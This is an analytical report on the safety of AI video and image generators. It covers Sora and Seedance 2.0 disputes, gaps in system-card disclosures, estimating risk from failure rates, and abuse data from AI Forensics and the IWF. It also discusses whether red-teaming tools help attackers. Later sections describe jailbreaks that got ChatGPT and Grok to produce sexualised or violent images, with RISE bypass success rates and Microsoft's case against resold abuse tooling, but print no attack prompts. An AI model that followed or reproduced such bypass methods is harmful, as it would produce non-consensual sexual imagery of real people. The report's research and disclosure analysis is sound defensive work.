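None of the categories in the evaluation table covered this problem. The table's only line on likeness concerns sexual content, and a clip of Martin Luther King Jr. telling jokes isn't sexual, violent or extremist. The table also has no line for copyright. *Sora (text-to-video model)*, a copy of a Wikipedia article and so a weaker source than the others, reports that Sora used copyrighted material by default unless the owners opted out. It also reports that programs for removing Sora's visible watermark appeared within a week of Sora 2's release.

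OpenAI kept changing the service after the card came out. The launch version restricted uploads showing photorealistic people. By March 2026, according to *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could upload photographs of family and friends after declaring that they had everyone's consent. OpenAI applied stricter content rules to these videos, but a declaration is a weak check because a vindictive former partner could make one falsely. The post includes no new failure rates, and the figures from September 2025 are for a service that handled such uploads differently.

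### The Seedance 2.0 dispute

Seedance 2.0 came out in China in early February 2026. On 10 February, Wu (2026) reported in *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* that the company had suspended the feature during internal testing.

Within days, clips of American film stars were circulating widely, including one of Brad Pitt fighting Tom Cruise. According to Asia Financial (2026), Disney and Paramount Skydance sent cease-and-desist letters, and Disney accused ByteDance of supplying the model with a pirated library of Disney characters. The Motion Picture Association alleged unauthorised use of American works "on a massive scale", and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA objected to the use of its members' faces and voices. ByteDance replied that it was strengthening its safeguards but did not elaborate.

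ByteDance reportedly shelved the overseas launch of Seedance 2.0 because of its copyright dispute with Hollywood, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 goes overseas after Hollywood copyright clash* (2026). When CapCut began the international rollout in March, it blocked videos based on images or footage of real faces. It also added filters for copyrighted material and an invisible watermark to help the company trace clips after people edited or shared them. The rollout began in countries such as Indonesia, Brazil and Mexico, then spread to parts of Europe and Japan, and reached the United States on 7 April.

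The Next Web (2026) called the safeguards "substantive, at least on paper", which seems fair, since the promise to block real faces is specific and checkable. But the block applies to uploads, and at least one of the February clips reportedly came from a one-line text prompt. ByteDance's announcement doesn't show how often the new filters stop a prompt that only describes an actor or a film character. Outside testing doesn't show this either. Jiang and colleagues measured how often Seedance 2.0 produced harmful clips, but their benchmark has no category for copyright or public figures.

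### The closure of Sora

On 24 March 2026, the day after its post about safeguards, OpenAI announced that it would discontinue Sora. It closed the app and website on 26 April and scheduled the API to close on 24 September. A spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) cited the company's focus and growing demand for computing power, and said that the research team would keep working on simulating the physical world for robotics.

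Press reports give similar reasons. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) notes that Sora used a lot of computing power while OpenAI faced stronger competition from Anthropic and Google. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company wanted to move resources to more profitable work. The closure also ended a partnership in which Disney had agreed to license its characters for Sora and take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026).

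None of these accounts attributes the closure to safety. Some critics criticized OpenAI for its business motive. In Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, one of them argues that six months of Sora had gotten people used to doubting what they see, and that the consequences would outlast the app. It would be a mistake to treat the closure as evidence that Sora's safeguards had failed, or as a case of a developer withdrawing a model because of test results.

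Sora may yet return. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026) cites a 12 October report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI was discussing access to the model with a start-up that makes AI video for filmmakers. The start-up's founders include the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Bill Peebles, who used to lead research on Sora. The talks were unfinished. The start-up would be able to customise the model substantially, but it was unclear whether it would receive the model's weights.

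If that happens, the figures in the Sora 2 card won't apply. They measure OpenAI's output checks, and the start-up might use different checks or change the model so that it makes different clips.

### What an outsider can check

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a template for safety disclosures. Developers would state whether red-teaming stopped at release or continued afterwards, whether the testers were internal or external, how many there were, which methods they tried, and which findings led to changes. The template is for open-weight models, but this information is just as useful for hosted ones. The table adds the figures a reader would need to interpret the results.

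| Disclosure | Sora | Sora 2 | Images 2.5 (still images) | Veo 3 | Seedance 2.0 (CapCut's announcement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | External, in nine countries | Internal and external | Not stated | Internal and external | Internal teams and an unnamed partner |
| Amount of testing | Over 15,000 generations | Thousands of prompts | Not stated | Stated only for bias | Not stated |
| Safety failure rates | A few areas | Six categories | Nine policy areas | None | None |
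| Wrongly blocked content | For some classifiers | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sample sizes | Exact or approximate | No | No, but partly deducible | Only for bias | No |
| Changes after testing | Described | Described briefly | General improvements | "Specific issues" fixed | Safeguards listed |

The first Sora system card is the oldest of the five cards but still has the most detail on testers and sample sizes. Developers could publish the missing counts with almost no effort and without helping attackers.

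Even with complete tables, outsiders would have to rely on the developer's choice of prompts and its labels. Nobody outside OpenAI can recalculate Sora 2's blocking rates, because that would require the unsafe clips, the labels and a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. The three-outcome format is easier for outsiders to test. A customer can see whether a request produced a safe image, an unsafe image or nothing, so an outside group could write its own prompts and measure the same three shares. Its results would differ from OpenAI's because of the different prompts, but a rate of 15% where OpenAI reports 1% would need an explanation.

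Anyone with an account can also check some of the safeguards directly, by looking for C2PA metadata in a downloaded CapCut clip or by uploading their own photograph to see whether the service refuses to animate it. Outsiders can't check the invisible watermark this way, because CapCut describes it as a tool for its own use.

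## How does a test result become an estimate of risk?

In OpenAI's tests, Sora 2's output checks missed 1.6% of the sexual clips that used a real person's likeness. On a live service, that miss rate could let through five such clips a month or five thousand, depending mainly on how many people ask for them. A success rate measures how often attempts to get a prohibited clip succeed. Risk is expected harm, so it also depends on how many people try, how often they retry, how badly a clip hurts someone, how far it spreads, how soon somebody detects it, and what the same people could have done without the system. Residual risk is the expected harm that remains after all the safeguards have acted.

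### From a rate to a number of clips

Take an invented service that generates 10 million clips a month. If 0.1% of those generations seek prohibited content and 5% of these attempts succeed, the service delivers 500 prohibited clips a month:

$$N\times a\times s=10{,}000{,}000\times 0.001\times 0.05=500$$

Here $N$ is the number of monthly generations, $a$ the share that seek prohibited content and $s$ the success rate per attempt.

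At a 5% success rate, a user who tries ten times has a chance of $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, of succeeding at least once if the attempts are independent. The real chance is probably somewhat lower, because some requests succeed much more easily than others.

The same 500 clips can also reach different numbers of people. If 10,000 people each try once, 500 of them get a clip. If 1,000 people each try ten times, about 400 of them get at least one. The table starts with those 1,000 people and changes one input at a time.

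| Change | Delivered clips a month | Chance that one person gets a clip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 40% |
| Monthly generations double, with twice as many people | 1,000 | 40% |
| Five times as many people seek prohibited content (0.5%) | 2,500 | 40% |
| Each person tries twenty times | 1,000 | 64% |
| Success rate falls to 1% | 100 | 10% |
| Success rate rises to 20% | 2,000 | 89% |
| Service closes an account after three failed attempts | 158 | 14% |

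Closing accounts helps almost as much here as cutting the success rate to 1%, as long as people can't open new ones. A test of the model and its filters would not measure the effect of this safeguard.

Risk also depends on what happens after delivery. If each of the 500 clips gains 200 views a day and the service or a platform removes it after five days, the clips get 500,000 views in total. Removal after one day cuts that to 100,000. But views are a crude measure of harm. A humiliating clip of a pupil may do its harm with only thirty viewers, all in the same class, and a blackmailer may never show the clip to anyone except the victim.

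The developer has to estimate all these inputs, and the share of requests that seek prohibited content is hard to measure. Counting blocked requests leaves out those the filter missed and includes legitimate ones it blocked by mistake. Reviewing a random sample avoids both problems but takes a lot of work. If reviewers find ten prohibited requests among 10,000, the true share could still be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%, at 95% confidence. In the example, that range alone means the estimate could be anywhere from 240 to 920 delivered clips, before accounting for any error in the success rate.

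The success rate also has to be weighted by the mix of requests that users make. Suppose a test finds that explicit requests succeed 2% of the time and disguised ones 20%. If nine in ten real attempts are explicit, the overall rate is 3.8%. If only half are explicit, the rate is 11%, and 10,000 attempts produce 1,100 clips instead of 380. A benchmark's own mix of requests is unlikely to match that of real users.

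### Why severe harms need their own count

Suppose 495 of the 500 clips show a trademark or some other mild violation, and five are sexual clips of real people. After a filter update, 245 mild clips and ten sexual ones get through. The total has fallen by almost half, to 255, but the number of people badly hurt may have doubled.

If the clips are weighted by severity, the comparison depends on the weight chosen. The update reduces total harm if one sexual clip counts as much as fewer than 50 mild ones, increases it if one counts as much as more than 50, and leaves it unchanged at exactly 50. No test can determine that weight, and a developer who picks it after seeing the results can make either version appear safer. It is better to report the two counts separately and set a limit for each.

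Averages also hide rare harms because tests find few of them. A test of 300 clips can miss a failure rate as high as 1% in the most serious category. With 200 real attempts a month, that rate would produce two clips. They would make up only 0.4% of the 500 but would probably be the most important entry on the list.

### What people ask for

Developers seldom publish how often users seek prohibited content. Some of the most direct evidence concerns still images and comes from AI Forensics, a non-profit research organisation. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) describes how AI Forensics set up a honeypot, or decoy, on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and try them free in a browser. It posted its own image-editing tools and recorded the requests. The tools never generated an image and gave every user a generic error message.

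In one week, the tools received 1,081 distinct requests in 33 languages. A vision-language model classified them, and people checked a subset of its classifications. The model labelled 73% of the requests as sexual. Of these, 83% (about 61% of all requests) were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture. Women made up 95% of the people targeted. Roughly 53 of the sexual requests, or 6.7%, targeted a minor.

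The 61% is not a suitable replacement for the 0.1% in the worked example. People who want such images have a reason to look for small, unmoderated tools, since large services are more likely to refuse them. Some users may have reworded a request after an error and tried again, and the researchers deliberately kept no data that would link those attempts to one person. Removing duplicates may also have raised the sexual share, if many people typed the same few words to remove a background. Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they did not advertise the tools for adult content. That is reasonable when comparing with tools that do, but the share for image editing in general could well be much lower.

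The experiment is more informative about whom people target. Only 3.6% of requests were for recognisable individuals. The rest were for ordinary people, though it is unclear how many of those pictured were real. A likeness test that uses only film stars would therefore cover very little of this demand.

Demand can also change faster than any testing schedule. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) counted search results for video generators on Reddit in November 2025. Grok Imagine, xAI's hosted generator, had a smaller share of the results in adult forums than in general ones. Weeks later, users applied Grok's image-editing feature to pictures of real people, and it produced up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour, according to reports that Kamachee and colleagues cite. At that rate, a service would pass the example's monthly total of 500 in under four minutes. A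 developer relying on the November count would have been badly unprepared, although that count covered a different feature and measured discussion instead of use.

### What investigators find

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to get it removed, counts the AI-generated videos its analysts assess. Its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* reports 3,443 photorealistic criminal videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. The Independent reported that the 2025 count had reached 1,286 by the middle of the year.

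The AI videos made up about 5% of the criminal videos that IWF assessed in 2025. Analysts put 65% of them in Category A, the most severe of the three categories in UK law, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos. Many use the likeness of real victims, who are harmed again even though the scene is AI-generated. These findings are good evidence for giving such material its own limit in a release decision.

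The counts are weaker evidence of how common the material is. They include only what analysts found, and a 260-fold rise from a base of 13 is no guide to next year's growth. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports a combined total of 8,029 images and videos in 2025, up 14%. Since videos went from almost none to 3,443, the number of still images must have fallen by about a third. But in October, IWF (2026) reported more AI images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) gives the figures as 6,310 and just over 4,500. IWF's October announcement had no new count of videos.

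The number of images is also not the number of children, because IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* warns that creators sometimes generate large sets showing the same child. Reports from children are closer to a count of victims. In the first half of 2026, a British service called Report Remove received 420 reports of sexual images that children believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI.

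None of these figures shows which model made a clip or how many attempts failed. A developer can use them to decide which harms need the strictest limits, but not to calculate a misuse rate for its own service.

### What would happen without the system

Some people who get a prohibited clip from a service would have made a similar one elsewhere. Marginal risk leaves out that part of the harm:

$$\text{marginal risk}=\text{expected harm with the release}-\text{expected harm without it}$$

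In the example, the service adds 100 clips if 80% of the 500 would have existed anyway, and 400 if only 20% would have. This difference in the estimate of substitution changes the answer as much as a fourfold change in the success rate would, and developers usually know far less about substitution than about the success rate.

There is a sensible case for basing release standards on marginal risk. If anyone can already download a model that makes the same clip, withholding the feature deprives legitimate users of it and may protect nobody. It may also push people from a service that keeps logs, marks its output and answers complaints to software that does none of these. For still images, at least, the alternatives are easy to find. When AI Forensics gave nine leading image-editing models a plain request to undress a person in an AI-generated picture, seven complied. Only 3% of the popular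 tools it audited on Hugging Face had code to check outputs, and none had code to check prompts or uploads.

Kamachee and colleagues reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that existing unsafe models make safeguards on new ones pointless. They argue that making abuse harder is valuable even when a determined person can still manage it. A teenager who would type a request into an app may not be willing to install a model, find a modified version and learn to use it, so the availability of open-weight models is weak evidence of what that teenager would do. However, this barrier is getting lower. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that single applications now combine abilities that used to require separate tools and technical skill.

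Their main evidence comes from three generations of Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight still-image models. Stability AI, the developer, trained the 1.x models on web data that included adult content, filtered it out for 2.x, and apparently included it again for SDXL. On Civitai, a site for sharing models and their output, three searches for adult content returned at least 179,345 results for 1.x, 128 for 2.x and at least 300,000 for SDXL.

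Filtering the data probably made 2.x much less useful for this purpose, although other changes to the model may have contributed. But the figures don't show that filtering reduced the total amount of such content, because people could keep using 1.x. The SDXL result suggests that later releases can still make a difference, because users took up the new model in large numbers even though an unfiltered predecessor was already available to everyone. Nobody knows how many of their SDXL images they would otherwise have made with 1.x.

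A similar concentration exists in video. Among four families of open-weight video models that could be compared on Civitai, Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 94% of the adult videos and 91% of the ordinary ones, so its general popularity explains most of its share of adult videos. Kamachee and colleagues also used adult content as a proxy for non-consensual content, which they could not count directly. Still, if users gather around whichever model works best, a release clearly better than its rivals may have a large effect on misuse even when worse alternatives exist.

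Marginal risk has another weakness as a standard, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If a rule allowed any release that adds no more than 10% to existing harm, ten developers could each add 10% in turn and comply, but harm would rise to $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6, times its original level.

The baseline of tools already available can also shrink. In May 2025, Civitai banned models made to reproduce real people. Users then saved more than 5,000 of these models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some remained for almost five months despite repeated requests to remove them. Better enforcement could make such models harder to find. A week after the honeypot report, the project's web page, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), described a prototype that automatically finds tools on the platform that can make non-consensual images. A developer who assumes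 that the tools available today will stay available may justify a release with a comparison that soon becomes outdated.

Marginal risk therefore seems most useful for deciding how much to spend on preventing mild harms that people can easily cause by other means. A fixed limit is safer for the gravest harms, because developers could otherwise excuse almost anything by pointing to another model that already does it. A developer that relies on marginal risk should state which alternatives it considered, when it considered them, and what level of user skill it assumed. It could measure marginal risk by giving two groups of ordinary users a harmless task about as difficult as the harmful one. One group would use existing tools and the other would also have the new model, and the developer would compare their success rates, time and costs.

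An open-weight release needs a stricter comparison because people will modify the model. The developer has to test copies that have been trained further, but Kamachee and colleagues found no mention of such tests for any of the ten popular video model families they reviewed. They also recommend releasing a model in stages. A developer could first run it as a hosted service and measure real demand, retries and abuse before deciding whether to release the weights. None of the ten developers reported doing this.

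### Ranking the findings

By this point an assessor may have dozens of findings that differ widely in severity and frequency. Several published schemes can help rank them, but none was designed for video generators.

The UK categories that IWF uses rank child sexual abuse material by the act it shows. They are clear, and analysts apply them consistently enough to compare one year with another, but they don't cover a faked news report or a voice copied without permission. A service needs a similar written scale for each kind of harm, with examples, so that two reviewers would put the same clip at the same level.

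NIST, the American standards agency, published a profile for generative AI in July 2024 as a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework. The profile lists twelve risks, including obscene and abusive content, threats to information integrity, and infringement of intellectual property, and suggests actions for each. It gives no formula for scoring a finding. It is most useful here as a checklist for spotting entire kinds of harm that the tests missed.

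OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) includes a scoring formula. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). The formula starts with a score from version 4.0 of CVSS, the usual severity scale for software flaws, and adjusts it for ten factors that can make a flaw worse in an AI agent, a system that plans and acts through other software. It also accounts for the threat and any mitigation.

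AIVSS would suit a service in which an agent edits clips and posts them to a customer's accounts. It suits content harms poorly because CVSS rates damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. A prompt that produces a degrading clip of a classmate may expose no data, alter no files and take nothing offline, so the flaw could score close to zero. CVSS can still rate the fault in likeness permissions described earlier.

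Adding or averaging scores of this kind can also mislead. *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, a third-party scoring tool, explains that CVSS scores are ranked labels, so the step from 2 to 5 need not equal the step from 4 to 7. A flaw that scores 8 is worse than one that scores 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. The tool therefore sorts findings into groups instead. The same caution applies to Promptfoo's 0-to-10 risk score.

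A simple approach is to sort findings by severity, then sort those of equal severity by the expected number of clips. The table does this for the 500 clips in the worked example. All its entries are invented.

| Finding | Severity | Clips a month | Easy to make elsewhere? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual clips of real children from uploaded photographs | Extreme | 2 | Irrelevant | Delay until repaired, or release without uploads of people |
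| Sexual clips of real adults from uploaded photographs | High | 40 | Only with some skill | Release without uploads of people |
| Realistic but false news footage | Medium | 150 | Yes | Release with visible labels and fast removal |
| Visible trademarks | Low | 308 | Yes | Release and repair later |

Sorting by number of clips would reverse this list, and the engineers would work on trademarks first. Removing uploads of people prevents only 42 clips, or 8% of the total, but it addresses both of the findings that could justify a delay. The developer would then have to repeat the tests, since people may try to get the same clips with written descriptions.

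OWASP intends its scores to inform a similar choice about whether to keep running an agent already in use, limit its features or withdraw it. Feature limits on an open-weight model would not last, so the two findings at the top of the table would be reasons to retrain the model or withhold its weights.

The decision should also record the assumptions behind it and a figure that would trigger a review. The table assumes that a service that allows uploads would produce 40 sexual clips of real adults a month. Many victims never learn that such a clip exists, so 40 credible complaints in the first week would mean the estimate was far too low, and the developer should switch off uploads while it investigates.

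## Do these tools help attackers as much as defenders?

Someone who finds a way to make a video generator produce a prohibited clip can report the method, use it or sell it, and the search and the software are the same in each case. An automated red-teaming framework concentrates on the attempts that come closest to succeeding, as an attacker would. Attackers and defenders differ in what they can see, what they pay, how many failures they have to find and what they can do afterwards. How much the tools help each side depends largely on whether the model runs on the developer's servers or on the user's own computer.

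### What each side has to do

| | Attacker | Developer of a hosted service | Developer of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | An account, or a private copy of an open-weight model | Every layer of the service | The model, but not the copies other people run |
| Cost | Enough attempts to get one clip | Enough attempts to cover every kind of harm | The same, all before release |
| Failures needed | One | As many as possible | As many as possible |
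| Repair | None; can move to another service | Can change the filters for every user at once | Can improve only later versions |
| Learning from use | Sees only their own results | Sees all requests, including failed attacks | Sees nothing once people have downloaded the model |

The cost difference is large for video. Cao and colleagues' prompt search rendered 26 clips per target. At Veo 3.1's standard price for eight-second clips, an attacker with one target would pay about $83, while a developer who checked all 123 targets would pay about $10,200. The researchers used an open-weight model on two workstation graphics processors, so someone with similar hardware would pay little beyond the electricity.

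A developer also needs a reliable automated judge, while an attacker can just look at the clip. People have to check the judge's accuracy. For *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (2026), a study of a weakness in still-image generators, each researcher reviewed about 560 safety-related samples by hand to validate the automated judges. They used human review only for this validation, to limit their own exposure to disturbing images.

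The hardest disadvantage to overcome is the number of failures. Suppose a system has $M$ separate weaknesses. The developer finds and repairs each one with probability $d$, and each of $n$ attackers finds it with probability $a$. If all these searches are independent, the chance that somebody finds a weakness the developer missed is

$$1-\left[1-(1-d)\left(1-(1-a)^n\right)\right]^M$$

Suppose a system has 20 weaknesses, the developer has a 90% chance of repairing each one, and each of fifty attackers has a 10% chance of finding each one, all independently. The chance that at least one attacker finds an unrepaired weakness is then 88%. If the developer's chance of repairing each weakness rises to 99%, the attackers' chance is still 18%. The developer may notice a successful attack and respond before it causes widespread harm, but even a thorough test before release can't guarantee that no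 attacker will succeed.

The formula is too pessimistic when attackers and developers use the same tool, because they tend to find the same weaknesses. A developer who runs the tool first can repair many of them before an attacker finds them, which is a good reason for developers to run every published framework against their own systems. Doing so offers little protection against an attacker with a private method.

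Logs should give the developer of a hosted service an advantage over attackers, because the developer can watch thousands of people probing the filters and turn their requests into new tests. But an attacker can do most of the searching on an open-weight model, where the developer sees none of it. Prompts that work on one model will often work on another, as with TEAR. The service's logs might then contain only the last few requests, some of which already work.

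### How quickly a hosted service repairs a weakness

A company that runs a hosted service can deploy a fix for all users within minutes, but it first has to read the report and find a fix that works. Mindgard, a British company that sells AI security testing, has reported several weaknesses in ChatGPT's image generation. These weaknesses involve still images, but the reporting channels are probably similar for video, and the weaknesses are probably about as hard to fix.

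One weakness in ChatGPT let users put fictitious and real people into sexualised images. Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) reports that the company found it on 1 January, told OpenAI on 28 January and published 22 days later, on 19 February. OpenAI later said it had fixed the problem. Mindgard replied that another approach still worked and showed the BBC a new image as evidence, according to MyJoyOnline's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, a copy of the BBC's report.

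In May, Mindgard reported a different weakness, in which a harmless-looking instruction led ChatGPT to produce gory and sexualised images. Mindgard received an automated reply. It believes OpenAI then tried to block the instruction, but it found that small changes got around the block. OpenAI added further safeguards after the BBC contacted it, but the researchers said more small changes still produced concerning images.

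Mindgard is the only source for the first block, and it has a commercial interest in showing that safeguards need outside testing. Still, OpenAI confirmed that it added safeguards after investigating. The sequence of events also matches the earlier warning about fixes that cover only the exact prompts on a list.

A competitor's system then proved to have the same weakness. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that Mindgard got similar images from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. An attacker who loses access to one service can try another, so whoever reports a weakness should tell every company whose system might share it. Telling more companies takes longer and makes it more likely that the details leak.

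*When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* received no faster response. Its researchers followed OpenAI's and Google's public guidance, which led them to a content report form and a feedback button inside Google's product. They submitted their findings on 24 August 2026 and had received no substantive reply from either company by 15 September. The companies may have been working on a fix without saying so. But channels like these also receive complaints about individual images, and a report of a general weakness could easily get lost among them.

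### Why open-weight models are different

People who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it after the developer publishes a safer version. A published attack therefore remains useful for as long as people use the older version.

Attack software often gives attackers little extra help because many open-weight models comply with plain requests. AI Forensics found this for image editing, and Jiang and colleagues found it for video. A red-teaming framework is more useful to an attacker when the developer has trained the model to refuse, but even then, further training may remove the refusals more reliably than any prompt.

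A company that offers an open-weight model through a website can still add its own filters and test them with the published attack. According to IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children*, AI Forensics recommended that Hugging Face check the prompts and outputs of the image tools on its platform. These checks would protect against misuse by people who use the tools in a browser, including many who lack the skill or hardware to run a model themselves, but would not affect downloaded copies.

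Attack tools therefore help attackers most against hosted services with good filters. Those are also the services that can act on a published weakness, so how quickly they respond matters a great deal.

### Criminal use

In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group in a federal court in Virginia, alleging that the group ran a criminal business using this kind of software. According to Microsoft, the group collected customers' login credentials from public websites, used them to get into accounts with access to Microsoft's AI services, and altered what those services could do. It then resold the access, with instructions for producing harmful images. In February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged developers, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said that the network's users had made intimate images of celebrities without their consent.

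These are a plaintiff's allegations, and they concern still images, but they show how a few skilled people can equip many others. The buyers didn't have to find a weakness or understand the software. They also used other customers' accounts, so those customers could be billed, and closing one account would do little to stop a buyer with access to another.

People also commit crimes with AI-generated video. The Internet Watch Foundation has counted cases, but we can't tell from its counts whether the creators had to defeat a safeguard. Restricting the publication of attack tools would not have stopped anyone who used an unfiltered open-weight model, because they had no safeguard to defeat.

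### RISE

*RISE* (2026) shows what is at stake in deciding whether to publish. It describes an automated framework for red-teaming still-image generators, developed by the AI security company White Circle. The company released a preprint in September, and the press covered the results in October. EURweb, an American entertainment news site, gives these success rates for getting the services to produce nudity they prohibit.

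| Model | Developer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | OpenAI | 13.3% |
| GPT-Image-2 | OpenAI | 3.3% |
| GPT-Image-2.5-Flare | OpenAI | 7.8% |
| Nano Banana 2 | Google | 9.5% |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | Google | 20.7% |

The figures are second-hand, since EURweb took them from another outlet, Startup Fortune, and none of them describes what ordinary users would see. An attack counted as successful if at least one of three images broke the nudity rules, so the share of individual images that broke the rules must be lower, unless every successful attack produced three such images. For Nano Banana 2.1, that share could be from 6.9% to 20.7%.

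Some press reports applied the 13% rate to more models than the table does. Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* gives it as the approximate rate for a group of models that includes GPT-Image-2, but in EURweb's figures it is the rate for DALL-E 3 alone, the oldest of the five. The rate for GPT-Image-2 was a quarter as high.

Both newer models, which White Circle tested after completing the original study, did slightly more than twice as badly as their predecessors. White Circle suggests that a more capable model may be better at following unusual instructions, or that the developers may have put more effort into new abilities than into safeguards, but it has no evidence for either explanation. The first would fit the video results in which weak models looked safe.

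The change mainly affects how long an attacker has to keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need 21 attempts for an even chance of at least one success against GPT-Image-2, and nine against GPT-Image-2.5-Flare. At three images per attempt, that is 63 images for the older model and 27 for the newer one. The older model is clearly harder to attack, but many people would be willing to generate 63 images if software automated the process.

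OpenAI's own tests of ChatGPT Images 2.5 found a much lower failure rate, 0.52%, on adversarial sexual prompts. Both results can be right. OpenAI's figure is for another version, Sunburst, and comes from a fixed set of prompts, while White Circle's software searched for ways past the safeguards and had three chances each time. But someone who read only the system card would not have known that a guided attack might succeed so much more often.

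White Circle needed no special access. According to Infobae, an Argentine news site, it used OpenAI's public API and wrote the attacks with a version of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight language models, downloaded from Hugging Face. A second publicly available model judged the images. Shilov argues that breaking a leading model's defences therefore doesn't require another leading model. His results support this for nudity in still images, but such a search on video would cost more and take longer.

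White Circle told some AI laboratories about its findings through shared contacts. Infobae doesn't say which laboratories, what they received or how long they had before publication. OpenAI and Google did not initially answer questions from the American technology site Ars Technica about the results. Personal contacts can be faster than a web form, but they work only for researchers who have them and leave no public record of when a company learned of the problem.

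According to Infobae and Watson, the company planned to present the study at NeurIPS 2026, a large machine learning conference in November, and to release the attack code so that developers could repeat the tests and strengthen their safeguards. Both reports came out before the conference, so they don't show whether the code is now public.

### Publish the tool, or hold it back?

Releasing the code would let other researchers check the results. For example, they could see whether White Circle also counted the images it used to choose an attack in the success rate, the mistake that inflated Cao and colleagues' early result. A record of every attempt without the prompts might be enough to check this and would give attackers little, but researchers couldn't use it to test whether the method works when someone else runs it.

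A public tool also lets people test a service without asking its developer. Shilov complains that the laboratories evaluate their own safety, publish their own results and set their own standards, and wants governments to require independent tests. White Circle would presumably benefit from such a rule, but the difference between its results and OpenAI's supports his point. The usual reply is that developers can share attack tools with approved testers. That is a reasonable compromise if someone independent decides who gets approval, because a developer who decides alone can leave out its critics.

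Supporters of open release also argue that companies fix weaknesses faster when they are public. The ChatGPT case supports this, because OpenAI acted after the BBC's enquiries, whereas Mindgard's earlier private report had received an automated reply. But the BBC did not publish the instruction, and enquiries from a journalist who had seen the images were enough to get a response. The case is therefore evidence that publicity speeds up repairs, but it does not show that publishing a working attack is needed.

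The main argument for restriction is that a finished tool helps people who couldn't have built one. Many people who make harmful images are not determined attackers. Infobae describes a study, released by Google in July, of internet users in the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom. Among those who admitted creating nude images with AI, 20% said they did it for fun or as a joke, and about a third said they were experimenting. The study concluded that mandatory safeguards could deter some of this abuse. People with weak motives may well give up after a refusal, but a website built on published attack code could lead them to try again.

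One argument for publishing these tools is that attackers can already get the parts. White Circle assembled its framework from public models, and the instruction Mindgard reported was a small change to one already widely shared. The prompts from Cao and colleagues' search were not clearly better than the public ones they started from, so withholding them probably protects very little. This argument is weaker when the published work contains something new. Some attackers also need a working program, not just the parts, as the buyers in Microsoft's case show.

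The other argument for restricting these tools is that developers can be slow to repair weaknesses. Its strength depends on how long the repair takes under each alternative. Suppose that 100 prohibited clips a month get through a little-known weakness, and that publishing a working tool raises this to 400 until the developer repairs it. If the developer would otherwise take a year, staying silent leads to 1,200 clips. Publication leads to fewer only if it brings a repair in less than three months. A private report that brings a repair in three months leads to 300.

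In this example, private reporting is best if the company responds, and publication becomes more attractive the longer the company delays. If small variations defeat the repair, the higher rate continues, which changes the calculation. For an open-weight model, no repair reaches existing copies, and the 400 a month could continue until people lose interest in the model. The figures are invented, but a researcher can replace them with estimates before deciding.

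Publishing attack prompts carries different risks from publishing the code that finds them. Anyone can paste a working prompt into a service, but the developer can block that prompt and similar ones. Running the code takes more skill, but it can produce new prompts after each repair. For a hosted service, it may therefore be safer to publish old prompts, once a repair has passed a retest, than to publish the code. The code is also more useful to developers, who need to search the repaired system again.

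### What researchers publish in practice

Most of the researchers here have chosen something between full release and secrecy.

| Work | Type of output | Published or planned | Withheld or restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues' T2VSafetyBench | Video | Benchmark and results | Prompts from attack methods, available on request for research |
| Cao and colleagues' frame-order study | Video | Proof, measurements and repairs | Harmful prompts and clips |
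| *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* | Still images | Materials for replication and defensive research | Harmful prompts and attacks on particular services |
| White Circle's *RISE* | Still images | Preprint and, according to its plan, the code | The code until the conference |
| The BBC's report on Mindgard | Still images | Description of the weakness | The instruction |

Cao and colleagues tested a reconstructed filter, so they also avoided giving readers a tested attack on a live product. The disadvantage is that each developer has to check its own service, and a company that doesn't want to know whether its service is vulnerable can ignore the result.

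Restricting access to the prompts in T2VSafetyBench lets a reviewer ask why a requester needs them before sharing the files. This safeguard depends on careful checks and on recipients not passing the files on.

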